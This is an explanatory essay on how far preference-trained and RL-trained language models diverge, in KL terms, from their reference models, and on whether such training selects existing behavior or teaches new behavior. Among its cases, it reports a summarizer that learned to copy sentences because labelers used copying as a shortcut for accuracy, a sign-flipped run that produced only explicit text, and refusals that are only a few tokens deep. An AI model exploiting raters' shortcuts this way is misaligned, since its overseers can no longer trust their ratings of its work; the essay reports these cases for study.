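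Small changes to each reply also accumulate. Raising a behavior from one in a million replies to 1 percent requires only 0.08 nats per reply. Over 100 replies, the total is about 8 nats, and the chance that the behavior appears at least once rises from 0.01 percent to 63 percent.

When preference training selects a character, later replies in a conversation may add much less KL divergence than the first. Once the policy has answered in character, the reference model predicts the next reply from text that includes that answer, and it may stay in character too. Measuring only opening replies would then overstate the divergence of later ones. If only later replies are measured, with the policy's own earlier answers in the prompt, the result could be close to zero even though the policy had changed character at the start.

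## What changed in models whose divergence was measured

Policies that ended 6 to 18 nats from their reference models wrote text that people clearly preferred, and the difference is visible in single samples. But chat models mostly choose the same tokens that their pretrained versions would have chosen. Researchers disagree about whether preference training selects behavior that a model already has or teaches it something new. Either way, a small divergence alone doesn't show that the model is internally unchanged.

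### Human preferences at 6 to 18 nats

| Policy | KL per response (nats) | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive continuations, 774M | 6 | Reference model | 86% |
| Cheerful continuations, 774M | 10 | Reference model | 88% |
| Final Reddit summarizer, 1.3B | 18 | Posters' own summaries | 61% |
| Final Reddit summarizer, 6.7B | 14 | Posters' own summaries | About 65%, adjusted for length |

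The first two results come from Ziegler and colleagues and the other two from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The win rates were measured against different baselines, so 86 percent at 6 nats and 61 percent at 18 nats don't show that more divergence made the text worse.

For each style, Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 book excerpts and showed labelers two continuations from each model. The majority of three labelers decided which model won. For an excerpt set in a police station, the reference model's three published continuations are all dialogue, while someone smiles in all three from the cheerful policy. For another excerpt, the reference model's continuations all contain speech, while the descriptive policy's have none and describe moonlight, a sword and a wrinkled nose.

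These changes could have taken even less divergence. If people's judgments formed one consistent ranking, picking the best of six samples by that ranking would win 86 percent of comparisons at about 1 nat. The policy's other 5 nats came from putting a period in the right place, winning by a wider margin, or making changes the labelers didn't care about.

The same labeling company supplied the training comparisons and the final judgments. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a high win rate therefore shows that these labelers prefer the policy's outputs, and their judgments may differ from what the researchers wanted.

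The later summarization project also had labelers rate summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The policy with a KL divergence of 14 nats received a 7 for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the SFT model of the same size and 23 percent for the posters' own summaries. The preference-trained models also scored higher on coherence, accuracy and coverage, and improved most on coverage.

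In one post, the writer asks for advice about a date at the beach. The SFT model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. The 14-nat policy's summary also says that this is the writer's first date, that the pair will cycle there and that the writer is nervous. Greater length accounts for about a third of the preference gap between the two models.

### Summarizers that learned to copy

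The most striking change in these early projects occurred in a model with no published KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and it became what they call a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped greetings and other preambles.

| Model | Copies whole sentences (Reddit; news) | Opens with the source's first three words (Reddit; news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit; news) |
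|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | — | 1.3%; 10.4% | 6; 6 |
| Pretrained GPT-2, then reinforcement learning | 71%; 98% | 28.3%; 77.6% | 26; 29 |
| SFT model | — | 1.5%; 9.4% | 8; 19 |
| SFT model, then reinforcement learning | 6%; 30% | 7.9%; 16.6% | 11; 20 |

Ziegler and colleagues explain the copying as a habit that training reinforced. The pretrained model already copied some of the time, those summaries were accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The labelers may also have checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. They preferred the copied Reddit summaries to the posters' own 96 percent of the time.

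The figures for opening words give a lower limit on the missing divergence. A rise from 1.3 to 28.3 percent requires a divergence of at least 0.64 nats, and a rise from 10.4 to 77.6 percent requires at least 1.25. The true values were probably higher, but copying may add less than it seems to, because once a summary has copied the first half of a sentence, the pretrained model may well give the second half a high probability.

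### Where in a response the divergence falls

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* uses token rankings to show where chat training changes an answer. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of the tokens in the Llama-2-7B chat model's answers were the pretrained model's top-ranked token, and 92.2 percent were among its top three.

Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", the start of a list or an apology. Facts mostly came from tokens that the pretrained model also ranked first. In one answer, these included the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-Instruct, which had gone through SFT but not reinforcement learning, showed a similar pattern.

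The KL divergence between the chat model and the pretrained model was highest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's chosen token was usually among the pretrained model's five most likely tokens. By then, the pretrained model's input included the opening of a chat-style answer, which made it more likely to continue in that style.

As in reasoning training, a few changed tokens can produce a substantial KL divergence. A token ranked below third has a probability of at most one quarter under the pretrained model. If the chat model is almost certain of that token, the position adds at least about 1.39 nats to the divergence. At 7.8 percent, a 200-token answer would have about 16 such tokens, which together would add at least about 22 nats.

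Refusals show why the first few tokens can matter so much. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat models began with a stock refusal such as "I cannot" about 96 percent of the time. The pretrained models rarely started a refusal but could already continue one. Giving them the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma.

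Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence at each token and found it much higher in the first few positions than later. They measured it on harmful answers written by another model, not on the chat models' own responses. The lower divergence at later positions was therefore measured on text that the chat models would almost never write. Reinforcement learning changes predictions on such text very little, because the policy rarely produces it and so is rarely rewarded or penalized for it.

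Newer safety training can change where in a response the divergence occurs. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the user's intent before it makes a decision. Its divergence from a version without the safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts.

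Both results come from developers measuring their own methods, but they suggest that the concentration of divergence early in older chat models' responses depended on how those models made decisions. If a model's first word determines whether it refuses, the model will differ most from its pretrained version at that word, while a model that reasons first can differ for much longer.

### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

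The clearest recent evidence on individual tokens comes from the Qwen Pilot Team's token-swapping experiments in *Sparse but Critical*. The team replaced the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B's tokens only where its predictions differed enough from the trained model's. The table shows how many tokens the team had to replace to roughly match the trained model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

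| Test | Trained version | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | Over 33% |

On AIME 2025, replacing 13 of the pretrained model's tokens with the SimpleRL model's choices raised its accuracy above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7 percent. In the reverse experiment, on AIME 2024, replacing 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the pretrained model's choices cut its accuracy from 25.5 percent to below 8.3 percent. Most of the replacements looked reasonable, and a person might have considered some of them interchangeable with the originals.

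Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so no single token accounted for the whole gain. The pretrained model couldn't have made the improvement alone, because the procedure used the trained model at every position to decide whether to replace the token and with what.

The tokens with the largest changes included common function words, words that direct the reasoning and parts of equations. Digits and mathematical operators changed much less. The same word could change by very different amounts depending on context. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although most of its occurrences barely changed.

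At these positions, the trained model's first choice was also the pretrained model's about 30 percent of the time. It was among the pretrained model's top three over 80 percent of the time for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the pretrained model was uncertain, while DAPO also changed some confident ones. The team adds that the rare cases where training promoted a very unlikely token may still matter for reasoning.

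These measurements don't automatically carry over to preference training, which rewards a whole style of response and often includes a KL penalty.

### Selecting existing behavior or teaching new behavior

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers asked whether preference training teaches a model new skills or concentrates it on a subset of what it already does. They called the question subtle and possibly ill-defined, but suggested that training might count as concentrating the model as long as reward rises in proportion to √KL. They had noticed that choosing the best samples from a fixed model, which can't teach the model anything, produces a similar relationship between reward and KL.

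A simple case shows why this proposal could work. Suppose the only rewarded behavior has a probability of e^−100 under the reference model, too low for it ever to be seen in a sample. Raising its frequency to 10 percent requires 9.7 nats, and raising it to 20 percent requires 19.5. Doubling the reward therefore takes about twice the divergence, whereas on the √KL line it would take four times as much. Learning one new behavior would thus bend the curve away from that line.

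A straight line is much weaker evidence that nothing new has appeared. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve, the best policy for each value of β stays on the line at any distance. At 14 nats, that policy's average score is one the reference model reaches in only about one of every 16 million responses. Whether that counts as existing behavior depends on how rare a behavior can be before it is considered new. The line also doesn't reflect changes that don't affect the reward.

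Korbak and colleagues make the selection view more exact by treating penalized training as Bayesian updating. A prior distribution describes what is likely before some evidence arrives, and a posterior distribution describes what is likely afterward. The prior is the reference model, the evidence is e^(r/β) for a response with reward r, and the posterior is the best possible policy. The goal of training is to bring the actual policy as close to that posterior as possible.

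On this reading, the penalty matters because it preserves much of the reference model's variety and fluency. Without it, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty contributes more to the method's success than maximizing reward does. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without a penalty tends to produce repetitive text, while some methods that train the model directly toward a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning.

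A posterior can't include anything the prior rules out completely, but a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The evidence can also be strong enough to leave little of the reference model's behavior in place. At a β of 0.05, a response that scores 1 point higher than another gains a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, in relative probability.

The Bayesian formula also describes the policy that training aims for, which a real run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a poor target and failing to reach a good one. Real training adjusts weights that many responses share, so it can change responses it never sampled in ways the formula doesn't predict. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain the √KL pattern in Anthropic's runs. The bell-curve calculation explains the pattern for an ideal policy, but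 not necessarily for a real one.

Gao and colleagues' point that a small, well-placed change can greatly alter behavior applies whether training selects existing behavior or teaches new behavior. A model can also become harmful while still writing natural language. In one run at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favored natural text that would get the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The divergence of that run is unknown, but the reference model could probably already write such text, which suggests that selection alone can produce very bad behavior.

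The small amount of human feedback in the early style tasks strongly suggests that training selected among kinds of text the model could already write. A choice among four continuations carries at most 2 bits of information, so the 5,000 choices used to train each style policy carried at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. That is far too little to teach a model how to describe a moonlit scene. Policies trained on 20,000 choices did no better, apart from small differences that could be due to chance.

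Prompting experiments support the same conclusion. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* gave pretrained models a system prompt and three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. On a test of 1,000 varied instructions, the prompted models matched or beat the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the pretrained models must already have been able to produce those answers.

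Reasoning is harder to classify. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what chat training changes is style, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. The AIME experiments show how both descriptions can fit the same model, because a series of individually ordinary choices can add up to a solution that the pretrained model would almost never write. For example, if the pretrained model gave each of 38 needed tokens a probability of one third, it would produce all 38 only about once in 10^18 attempts. The real odds of a correct answer are much better, since other choices can also lead to one.

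The evidence better supports describing preference training on short texts as selection among behaviors already present in the starting model. This description is less convincing for long reasoning, where "already present" can mean either that the starting model was likely to produce each step or that it was likely to produce the whole solution.

### From "a few nats" to "unchanged underneath"

When the divergence is only 3 nats, a typical response is about 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so the reference model would probably produce similar responses within a few dozen samples. Concluding that the underlying model is unchanged requires further assumptions about the outputs, the reference model and the prompts.

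The KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses, so it shows almost nothing about how the policy would continue text it no longer writes. Qi and colleagues had to supply such text themselves to examine this. In the two chat models they tested, predictions for later tokens had changed relatively little, but a model with the same KL divergence on its own responses could have changed much more.

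Output probabilities also don't reveal how a model computes them, so showing that a skill or piece of knowledge survived requires testing it directly.

Published KL figures measure divergence from the reference model, so they leave out the effects of earlier training. For most chat models, that earlier training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and for the style policies it is the extra training on books.

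*ShallowDefend* shows that the measured change depends on which model the trained one is compared with. After the decision, the trained model's predictions become nearly the same again as those of a version without the safety training. But they differ sharply from the pretrained model's predictions from the first token and stay different throughout the response.

The starting model also affects what training does. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of human feedback, the summarizer that started from pretrained GPT-2 copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the one that started from the SFT model. The two summarizers would have behaved very differently even if each had ended at the same KL divergence from its own starting model.

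In *SAVeR²*, the per-token divergence was high on safety prompts and very low on general ones, so the model could look heavily altered or nearly unchanged depending on which prompts were tested.

Changes can also extend beyond the prompts used in training. OpenAI trained its summarizers on Reddit posts, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that they also wrote much better summaries of news articles than models that had only SFT on Reddit posts. The larger summarizer did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. The published divergence of 14 nats has no separate value for news articles, so it doesn't show how far the policy had moved on them.
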